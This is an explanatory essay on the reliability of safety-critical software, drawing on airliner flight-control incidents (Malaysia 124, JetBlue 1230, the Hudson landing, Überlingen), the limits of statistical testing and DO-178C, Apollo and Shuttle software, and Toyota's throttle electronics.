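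On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth, pitched up by itself, rose about 3,000 feet and slowed almost to a stall. The crew recovered and returned to Perth without injuries. The 777's main inertial unit had six accelerometers so that it could keep working if some failed. According to the ATSB, one had failed in 2001, and the software had excluded it since then. When a second one failed on this flight, a software error let data from the first back into the calculation.

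Nobody had replaced the unit after 2001, because it was built to keep working with a failed part. This saved maintenance, but it used up some of the spare capacity and made safety depend on the software continuing to ignore a part known to have failed. The FAA ordered airlines to return to an earlier version of the software.

### JetBlue 1230

Twenty years later, another regulator ordered a return to earlier software, this time for a large part of the world's airliners. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB account reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

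The suspected part is the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Each A320 has two. JetBlue identified the second one as the cause in a service report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The NTSB wrote in an early notice, published in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the upset probably happened while control was switching between the two computers.

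On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, but gave no more detail of the mechanism (Airbus, 2025). A particle that strikes a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. According to Airbus' alert to airlines the same day, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the problem affected only one hardware type running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions were not vulnerable, so airlines had to go back to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight.

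*Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most could load the old software in a few hours, and fewer than 100 were still waiting by 1 December. In the US, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft needed the change, at a labour cost of $255 each. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the withdrawn version was a safety improvement designed to protect against loss of control in flight. Regulators gave up that benefit because the older version had no record of this problem.

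The explanation remains unsettled. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC), points out that the Sun was producing no burst of high-energy protons on 30 October, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. Airlines could avoid flying during a solar storm, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so the computers have to tolerate them. SIDC also reports that Airbus simulated possible causes and ruled out all but a particle strike, which is weaker evidence than finding the corrupted data.

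AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault in these computers. No court has ruled on that claim.

The NTSB has so far been more cautious than Airbus. It lists a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. It had the two computers examined at Thales in France, and the investigation remained open. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still bans L104 on the affected aircraft and describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". It now lets airlines install other approved versions as well as L103+.

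Particle strikes are a known hazard, and redundancy should cope with them because a strike affects one channel at a time. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual defences: three channels make the same calculation and vote, and memory chips correct flipped bits. Software can also protect data. The A380 landing gear program, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. Daniels suspects that software version L104 added a function that the other channel did not check and whose data lacked such protection. He presents this as a guess, but it would explain why a particle strike, which must also hit computers running older versions, caused an upset only with the new one.

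### Tests for a voting scheme

A voting scheme can pass every test in which one sensor fails cleanly and stays failed. A reviewer should ask for tests of messier cases:

1. **Spikes at every interval.** Feed one channel false values and vary their size, length and spacing, with steps no longer than one cycle of the computer. Concentrate on the moments when timers expire. If only a 0.04-second window is dangerous, two spikes at a random spacing of up to ten seconds will hit it once in 250 tries.
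2. **Two channels stuck at the same value.** Keep the third correct and change the aircraft's speed and attitude. The test fails if the system rejects the correct channel and no other check notices.
3. **A failed part that comes back.** Fail one sensor, switch the power off and on, then fail another. The system should continue to exclude the first.
4. **Corrupted memory.** Flip bits in critical values one at a time, including while control passes from one computer to another. Repeat this after each software update, even if the update seems unrelated.
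5. **No majority.** Make all three channels disagree, and check what the system does with its last value, how long it keeps using it and what the crew sees.

Tests can't show how often channels will fail together, so the reviewer also needs a list of everything they share, including power, cooling, software, suppliers, requirements and any mechanic who works on all of them on the same day. If the safety case multiplies the channels' failure rates, the designers should state what fraction of failures they assume to have a shared cause and why. The reviewer can then redo the calculation with 1, 5 and 10 percent. The design fails if it meets its limit only when that fraction is assumed to be zero.

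Airlines should also report every occasion on which the computers reject a sensor, even if the flight was normal. The 2006 data spikes on the aircraft that later flew as Qantas 72 could have been an early warning if someone had fed them into a simulation of the flight-control computers.

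## Showing that software is reliable enough: Apollo, the Space Shuttle and Toyota

Voting protects an aircraft from a broken sensor, but the voting program may contain mistakes. Before the system has seen much service, someone has to judge how often those mistakes will matter. As evidence, builders can offer tests, a record of how they developed the software, and analysis of the code.

| Evidence | What speaks for it | How it misleads | Warning sign |
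|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | They exercise the real program and can expose faults nobody thought of | Too few hours, or inputs unlike those in service | A tiny failure rate with only a few thousand hours behind it |
| Development process | Reviews prevent or catch many mistakes early | A careful team can still produce a bad program | Engineers write tests from the finished code to fill gaps in a coverage report |
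| Analysis of the code | A proof can cover every input for one stated property | The analyst's picture of the hardware may be wrong | Analysts rely on the maker's description of a part they have not examined |

### Why tests alone can't reach 10⁻⁹

If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a program with rate λ would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. For the limit on catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years.

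| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One copy running | 100 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airplanes would fly 60 million hours in its lifetime. Even if the software never failed in that time, the record would support a failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is fifty times too high.

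In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer with no prior opinion who has seen software run for t₀ hours without a failure. That observer should put the probability that it survives another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 1,000 more is even, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

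One way engineers have tried to get around this is to repair each fault as tests reveal it and extrapolate the improvement. In test data that Butler and Finelli re-analysed, each repair made one program about four times more reliable. At that pace the team would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns in a command and control system, where the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total test time grew almost twelvefold. Returns diminish because the common faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Running several separately written versions doesn't get around the problem either, because, as the Knight and Leveson experiment showed, their failures are not independent.

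Speeding up the tests helps when a program rarely receives inputs. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it could meet the target in 16 days of testing. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) acknowledges that faster computers have since made much larger simulated tests practical. The results of those tests, however, depend on whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one.

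A good development record is only weak evidence that a company's next product will be reliable enough. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, an observer who started with no opinion should still give the next project a 1 in 12 chance of failing. This calculation also counts a project as a success only if it met the full 10⁻⁹ requirement, which nobody could have verified for the ten earlier products.

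Some engineers, including Leveson in her retrospective on the Therac-25, conclude that nobody should attach probabilities to software. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone expresses it as a number. Both sides accept that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ before software enters service. A probability seems most useful as a limit on how far a designer may rely on a program. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, safety analysts could never assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed a separate safety mechanism.

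### What DO-178C asks for instead

DO-178C is the main standard for development assurance, which regulators accept in place of a failure rate for software. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011. The standard assigns software a level based on the worst failure condition the software could cause: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. Higher levels have more objectives, and developers may propose their own ways of meeting them.

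Traceability is one of these objectives. Every requirement must be linked to code that implements it and a test that checks it. Reviewers also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, and code without one has no reason to be there. On Ariane 5, a backward trace could have led reviewers to ask why the alignment function ran after lift-off, although someone would still have had to reject "commonality" as an answer.

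Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take an invented rule that lets thrust reversers open only if the wheels carry weight and at least one of two wheels is spinning. Trying every combination would take eight tests. MC/DC needs four:

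| Test | Weight on wheels | Left wheel spinning | Right wheel spinning | Reversers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Locked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Locked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the weight, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024. The method finds many logic errors, such as an "and" typed for an "or". But test 3 describes an aircraft skidding along a wet runway with its wheels stopped, when the pilots need the reversers. The test still passes, because the program locks the reversers as the requirement specifies.

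Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, explains that the standard relies on this division of labour. Other engineers must supply requirements that are complete and safe, and DO-178C then covers only whether the software meets them. He also stresses that coverage analysis is a check on tests, which engineers should derive from the requirements. A team that writes extra tests by looking at the code can reach 100 percent and learn little. (Coverage means even less for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers and not on branches in its code.)

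Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the standard demands a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that software achieves it, adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification". Holloway defended the standard around 2012 by pointing out that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aviation accident to a software error in two decades under the previous edition. The two 737 MAX crashes came later, but they also fit his claim if the fault lay in the requirements for MCAS and not in its code.

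The good safety record of aircraft software also owes something to redundancy, hazard ratings and pilots, so it does not show which of DO-178C's objectives are worth their cost. When NASA researchers reconstructed the reasoning behind the standard for the FAA, they often found no explanation of why a set of objectives was sufficient. Graydon and Holloway concede in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether such standards work.

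### Apollo 11: surviving an overload

The Apollo programmers at MIT recognized that their software might meet conditions they had not foreseen. Space engineers had an early warning in 1962, when the Mariner 1 probe was lost after launch. One of the two errors behind the loss was a missing symbol in the guidance equations that programmers worked from, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Practicing Safe Software*.

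The lunar module's computer had about 2,000 words of working memory. It ran many small jobs in turn, and higher-priority jobs could interrupt lower-priority ones. Each job occupied a 12-word block of memory called a core set, and the lunar module had seven of these blocks, as Discover's *Apollo 11's 1202 Alarm Explained* describes. During the landing, the largest job ran every two seconds to update the module's position, steer it and set the engine's thrust.

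During the Apollo 11 landing on 20 July 1969, the rendezvous radar, which the crew did not need for landing, sent the computer meaningless pulses. Eyles, who had programmed part of the landing software, reports in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that counting them took about 13 percent of the computer's time. If the landing work needed 1.8 seconds of every two-second cycle (an illustrative figure), the radar's 0.26 seconds would leave only 1.74, and each cycle would end with work unfinished. The next cycle started anyway, while the unfinished job still held its core set, the block of memory assigned to it. After several cycles no core set was free, and the computer displayed alarm 1202.

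The alarm triggered a restart. The software cleared its list of jobs and resumed only those that the programmers had protected, each from its last saved point. Navigation, steering and engine control continued. The restart removed the backlog, along with a display the crew had requested that had added to the load. The computer restarted five times during the descent.

The controllers in Houston also had to know that the alarm was harmless if it didn't keep recurring. About two weeks earlier they had wrongly called off a simulated landing over a similar alarm. John Garman, a young NASA engineer, then wrote a list of the alarms and what to do about each. During the real landing he recognised the code, and the guidance officer, Stephen Bales, told the flight director to continue. Michael Collins, in orbit above, was still looking for the code in his checklist when Houston answered, as he recalls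 in Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11*.

Apollo 11 is good evidence for building software that sheds work and recovers, because the restart handled an overload that nobody had predicted for that flight, but it is poor evidence that the software had few faults. Eyles describes a second, less famous problem on the same descent, in which erroneous data about the engine left the throttle control barely stable and the thrust fluctuated wildly. All six Apollo landings succeeded, but by the same statistics as before, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent per landing.

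### The Space Shuttle: what the money bought

Four of the Shuttle's five main computers ran identical software, the Primary Avionics Software System, written by IBM. They compared results and could outvote a broken machine. But a programming mistake would have affected all four, so the fifth computer ran a smaller backup program written by Rockwell. The astronaut Mike Mullane recalls on Amazing Stories that the commander or pilot could switch to the backup by pressing a button on the control stick. No crew ever switched to it in flight.

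The primary software became famous for its low error count. In a 1996 magazine article, the journalist Charles Fishman reported that the last eleven versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had contained 17 known errors in total. Developers inspected each other's work before anyone ran it, and a separate group of verifiers looked for errors they had missed. For every error, the team recorded when it was introduced and why earlier checks had missed it, then searched for similar errors and changed the process that had let it through. About 260 people did this work at a cost of about $35 million a year, or roughly $83 per line of code.

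The Shuttle software still had dangerous faults. Leveson, who led an outside review of it in the early 1990s, wrote that engineers had found 16 errors of the highest severity in released versions. Eight of these had flown, but none was triggered in flight.

The first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, failed because of a timing fault. About 20 minutes before the planned launch, the crew tried to start the backup software, and it would not synchronise with the primary system. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, explains that with the primary software already running in that state, the backup could not have started properly at all. The cause dated from the moment when technicians had switched on the first of the four primary computers, many hours earlier:

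1. The first computer to start chose a reference time for the whole system. The programmers expected its list of scheduled events to be empty at that point, in which case it would use the current time.
2. Some two years before the launch, a programmer had changed a routine that ran during start-up, and as a side effect it put an entry in the list. At first this did no harm.
3. A later change to a delay created a chance of about 1 in 67 that the computer would choose a reference time one cycle out of step.
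4. The other primary computers copied the first and agreed with one another. The backup, which listened to the same data lines, found information arriving at the wrong moment and ignored it.

Technicians restarted the primary computers, and the Shuttle flew on 12 April. Testers would have needed about 200 fresh starts of the whole system to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-67 fault. Both changes had gone through review. Garman's *STS-1 Failure to Sync* blames change itself.

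One explanation for the Shuttle's record is its method, especially the habit of tracing each error back to the development process. Another is the project's narrow scope. The team maintained one program for one vehicle, one customer and the same few computers, with requirements documents running to tens of thousands of pages, and it changed only a small part of the code between flights. The third is money, since few commercial projects can afford one person for every 1,600 lines. Nobody ran the same method with a small budget or on a sprawling product, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed. The timing fault suggests that the method, at least in its 1981 form, was not enough by itself. Errors declined over the following years while the customer and vehicle stayed the same, which suggests that the method contributed something, but old code also improves because people keep finding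 its faults.

The Shuttles flew about 31,700 hours over 135 missions without losing a vehicle to software. That record supports a failure rate below about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is not low enough to meet even the airliner limit for a major failure condition. The real rate may have been much lower, but there were too few flight hours to show it.

### Toyota: looking for a fault after the crash

In older cars a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota replaced the cable with electronics. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far the throttle should open, and a motor moves the valve. Two more sensors measure the valve's actual position. A second chip monitors the main processor. If the computer detects a fault, it can cut the motor's power, and springs then return the valve almost to its closed position.

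Thousands of drivers complained that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves. Many of the complaints came after a well-publicised crash near San Diego in August 2009, in which an oversized floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal and four people died. Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. People still disputed whether the electronics could also cause such accidents.

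The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers tested cars and circuits and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic cause for large, uncommanded throttle openings. They found that two faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a pressed pedal, but saw no sign in warranty records that this was happening on the road. They wrote that finding no proof did not clear the system, because no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could show that such complex electronics had no errors.

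The plaintiffs' experts had longer to study the code. In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped off an exit road in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, Michael Barr, a specialist in embedded software, testified that one changed bit in memory could stop a task that controlled the throttle and also ran several of the safety checks. When engineers changed such a bit on purpose in tests, the task stopped and the throttle stayed open. One check on the second chip could still respond to a change in braking, but Barr said a driver who was already braking would have had to release the pedal first. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed that the main memory could correct such errors, and that the program used far more of one critical memory area than Toyota had told NASA. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University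 criticised the development process, including the use of thousands of variables that any part of the program could alter.

This testimony undermined one of the assumptions behind NASA's analysis and showed that the safeguards shared a weakness. It did not show that a bit had changed in Bookout's car, because such a fault may leave no trace. Her lawyers cited long skid marks as evidence that she had been braking, while Toyota argued that she had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury only had to decide which account was more likely. It found against Toyota, awarded three million dollars in compensation, and held that the company had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury considered further damages.

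There is strong evidence that pressing the wrong pedal explains many of the other cases. NHTSA examined data recorders from 58 Toyotas that had crashed after reported unintended acceleration, and 35 of them showed no braking. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may respond to a surge by pressing harder. The brakes are also normally stronger than the engine. When Car and Driver magazine tested a Camry at 70 miles per hour with the throttle held fully open, it stopped in 190 feet, only 16 feet more than with the throttle closed. A real stop may be harder, because a driver who pumps the brakes with the throttle open can lose much of the power assistance.

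But the recorders received their pedal data from the car's other computers, including the engine computer under suspicion, so their data is not fully independent evidence. And a pattern across dozens of crashes does not establish the cause of any one of them, especially if the software fault is rare. If pedal mistakes caused 99 out of 100 such crashes and electronic faults caused the rest, a sample of 58 would have a better than even chance of containing no electronic case.

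In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation by the US Justice Department. The company admitted to misleading customers and regulators about floor mats and sticking pedals. The agreement did not address the throttle software, although people often cite it as an admission that the software was defective.

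## Dividing authority between pilots and automation: envelope protection and Überlingen

Pilots make mistakes, and nobody can prove before a system enters service that its software will never give a wrong command. Designers decide years in advance which one prevails when the two conflict. They can make the software refuse a pilot's input, resist it until the pilot pushes harder, or only give advice. Giving the software final authority can prevent some crew mistakes, but may leave the crew helpless when the software is wrong. Pilots with final authority can correct the software, but they can also override it by mistake.

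### Hard limits and soft limits

Envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within limits of angle, speed, bank and load. Airbus has used hard limits since the A320 entered service in 1988. They apply in "normal law", the control rules the computers use when everything important is working. A pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side cannot bank the A320 beyond 67 degrees. In a level turn at that angle, the wings carry about 2.5 times the aircraft's weight (2.5 g), which is also the most the software allows. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. According to the pilots' study notes *A320 Flight Control Laws*, the bank limit falls to 45 degrees when angle-of-attack protection is active. Full back stick produces the highest angle of attack the software permits, slightly short of a stall.

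Airbus (2023) explains that these protections survive any single failure, but that certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The computers then switch to alternate law, as they did on Air France 447, or to direct law, in which the control surfaces directly follow the stick.

Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, the 777 and 787, have soft limits. The controls get heavier as the aircraft nears the edge of its envelope, and a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

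| | A320, normal law | A320, alternate law | A320, direct law | Boeing 777, normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | At most 67° | No limit | No limit | The wheel resists beyond 35° |
| Load, flaps up | −1 to 2.5 g | −1 to 2.5 g | No limit | The column gets heavier as the load rises |
| Pitch | 15° down to 30° up | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Angle of attack | Stays short of a stall | A nose-down tendency that the pilot can override, and a warning | A warning | The column resists, and the pilot can override it |

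The best argument for hard limits is that they help a pilot who is surprised near the ground. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without having to judge how close the plane is to a stall. Airbus tells crews to do this "without any limitation", but also to start the stall recovery at once if a stall warning sounds, because the protection may have lapsed. So the right reaction depends on which flight control law is active, which a frightened crew may not know.

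Boeing's approach is based on the argument that designers can't foresee every emergency. A pilot may accept damage to the aircraft to avoid a crash, and the computer may be acting on false data.

### Testing the two philosophies

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP without fly-by-wire controls, lost power on one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The captain left the autopilot on while the speed fell and the aircraft tended to roll towards the dead engine. When he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dived about 30,000 feet. The pilots pulled out at around 5 g, twice the load the designers had allowed for in normal service. This tore off parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed and everyone survived.

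Supporters of soft limits argue that an Airbus would have blocked that pull. This can matter, because an aircraft diving at 45 degrees at a steady 250 metres per second needs about 3,700 feet to level out at 2.5 g and about 1,500 feet at 5 g. According to *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, from the training site The Wise Pilot, Airbus computers relax most limits in an extreme attitude, such as a bank beyond 125 degrees, but keep the load limit. However, a working bank limit would probably have prevented the roll that started the dive, and nobody knows whether the crew needed 5 g. The flight is therefore a good argument for letting pilots exceed the load limit in an emergency, but a weak argument against limiting bank.

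Air France flight 296 crashed at an air show at Habsheim in eastern France on 26 June 1988, killing three of the 136 people aboard. The captain, Michel Asseline, had planned to fly an A320 slowly past the crowd at 100 feet with the nose high, to show what the envelope protection could do. He flew past at about 30 feet with the engines at idle and added power too late to clear the trees beyond the runway. Asseline maintained that the engines were slow to respond and that the computers kept him from raising the nose. The investigators blamed the low height, the low speed and the late power. The aircraft was already close to its maximum angle of attack, so pulling harder would have gained little lift and might have stalled it. The crew had planned the flight around the protection, which worked but could not supply height or thrust.

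US Airways flight 1549, another A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York on 15 January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. Losing both engines threatened the electrical supply, which could have taken the aircraft out of normal law. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, and the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) credits this with keeping the stall protection available.

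The same protection made the touchdown harder. Below 100 feet, the captain pulled his stick further and further back to raise the nose and slow the descent. The angle of attack was still below the maximum, but a software term that damps slow oscillations in height and speed weakened the response. The aircraft hit the water with its nose 9.5 degrees up, descending at about 750 feet per minute, according to investigation data quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*. The water damaged the rear fuselage and entered the cabin.

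According to an FAA page, the protection "inhibited the flare" (the nose-up movement before touchdown). The NTSB used the milder word "attenuated" and also blamed the captain's difficulty in holding his intended speed, which had left the aircraft close to the limit before he began to flare. The software probably made the touchdown somewhat rougher, but it also let him pull fully back at 125 knots with no thrust and no risk of a stall.

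A hard limit is most dangerous when its sensors are wrong, as they were on Qantas 72. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze after takeoff from Bilbao. The flight computers used the frozen readings, calculated that a stall was near and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots could hold it level only by keeping the stick about halfway back, until they switched off an air data unit. This put the aircraft in alternate law, a control mode without that protection. Europe's regulator then ordered airlines to give every crew a similar procedure, which was to switch off two of the three air data units. Pilots can therefore override Airbus's hard limits, but they need to know which switches to use.

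Accident statistics don't show which philosophy is safer, because the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways and serious upsets are rare. Hard limits on bank and angle of attack look like the better default, since pilots lose control more often than protections malfunction, but only if the sensors are reliable and pilots have a quick way to turn the limits off. The case for a hard load limit is weaker, because structures must withstand 1.5 times the limit load, and a pilot about to hit the ground could use that margin.

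### When the advice conflicts

In most aircraft, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) advises the crew, as an air traffic controller does, but cannot move the controls. Before 2003, the international rules were unclear about which one pilots should follow when the two disagreed.

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed, and it recalculates the time to the closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before the closest approach and a resolution advisory about 35 seconds before. A resolution advisory is an order to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".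 The pilots should start to climb or descend within five seconds, at 1,500 feet per minute.

This works only if neither crew does the opposite. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan mixed up two flights and told a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend towards a DC-10 of the same airline. TCAS told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain could see the other aircraft and believed the controller had taken it into account, so he kept descending. The DC-10 descended too. The crews avoided a collision at the last moment, but the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people aboard the 747 (SKYbrary, *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*). Fullbrook (2002) reported a gap of 10 metres, while the investigators' final report put the vertical distance at 20 to 60 metres.

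The investigators' interim report, released in June 2001, recommended a study of how pilots react to collision warnings, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). Their final report, published on 12 July 2002, asked for international rules that give TCAS instructions priority over the controller's. Eleven days earlier, a collision involving the same conflict between instructions had killed 71 people over southern Germany.

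### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev Tu-154M of Bashkirian Airlines was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard. A DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, with times in UTC.

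| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic." The aircraft are 9.9 nautical miles apart. | "Traffic, traffic." The copilot has left his seat for the lavatory. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The captain tells the pilot flying to descend. | |
| 21:34:56 | The descent begins. TCAS: "Climb, climb." | TCAS: "Descend, descend." The captain starts down about two seconds later. |
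| 21:34:59 | The copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down. | |
| 21:35:02 | The pilot flying pulls back a little, and the rate of descent stops growing. | |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order, then places the other aircraft to the right. It is on the left. | |
| 21:35:05 | The pilot flying pushes forward again. | The copilot, on his way back, sees the traffic. |
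| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "Increase descent." |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "Increase climb." The copilot repeats that it says to climb. | |
| 21:35:30 | | The copilot urges the captain to "descend hard". |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | |

TCAS had assigned the directions based on the Boeing being about 50 feet lower. If both crews had followed TCAS, each aircraft would have moved about 700 feet, and they would have passed about 1,400 feet apart. The BFU also concluded that the controller's late order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

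The Tupolev's captain was an instructor sitting in the right-hand seat. The copilot who questioned the descent sat behind the pilots and had no assigned duties on this flight. The BFU thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. By the time TCAS issued its "climb" command, they were already carrying out the descent, which they took to be the solution, and the controller's second order seemed to confirm it.

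The rules partly supported the Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, told pilots that nothing in its TCAS procedures prevented them from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". Its warning never to manoeuvre against a resolution advisory was in an annex of mostly technical specifications. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS but also described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. The crew had passed a TCAS course but had never practised using the system in a simulator, because their simulator didn't have it.

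### One controller and two screens

Two controllers were on duty at the Zurich control centre that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15, a custom that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors, so the radar was running in a fallback mode without the visual alert that warns of a coming conflict between aircraft. The remaining controller didn't know the alert was missing. It would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off.

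The controller also had to handle a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, on another frequency at a second workstation, and he lost time trying to call the airport on a faulty backup telephone. A colleague in Karlsruhe saw the conflict at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to call him. To keep the aircraft safely apart, the controller should have ordered the Tupolev down by 21:33:49, a minute earlier than he did. After seeing it start to descend, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

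FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. But even full staffing at the centre would not have removed the contradiction in the rules, and another crew could have faced it.

### The remedies

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots obey TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless obeying would be too dangerous. ICAO changed its procedures to match in 2003, which brought them into line with existing American practice, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on the pilots' site Code7700. TCAS deserves precedence in the last half-minute because it has fresher data than a controller, whose radar picture in Zurich updated every 12 seconds. It also coordinates with the other aircraft, which neither a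 controller nor a pilot looking out of the window can do.

A clear rule works only if every crew follows it, so engineers also changed the collision-avoidance logic. The version on both aircraft could reverse its orders, but only under strict conditions that kept it from changing them too often. One condition was that the aircraft be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were less than 100 feet apart vertically as they descended, so the system did not reverse its orders. A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending. The later version 7.1 detects when two aircraft are moving the same way despite opposite orders, and can then reverse the orders. European rules required it on existing airliners by December 2015.

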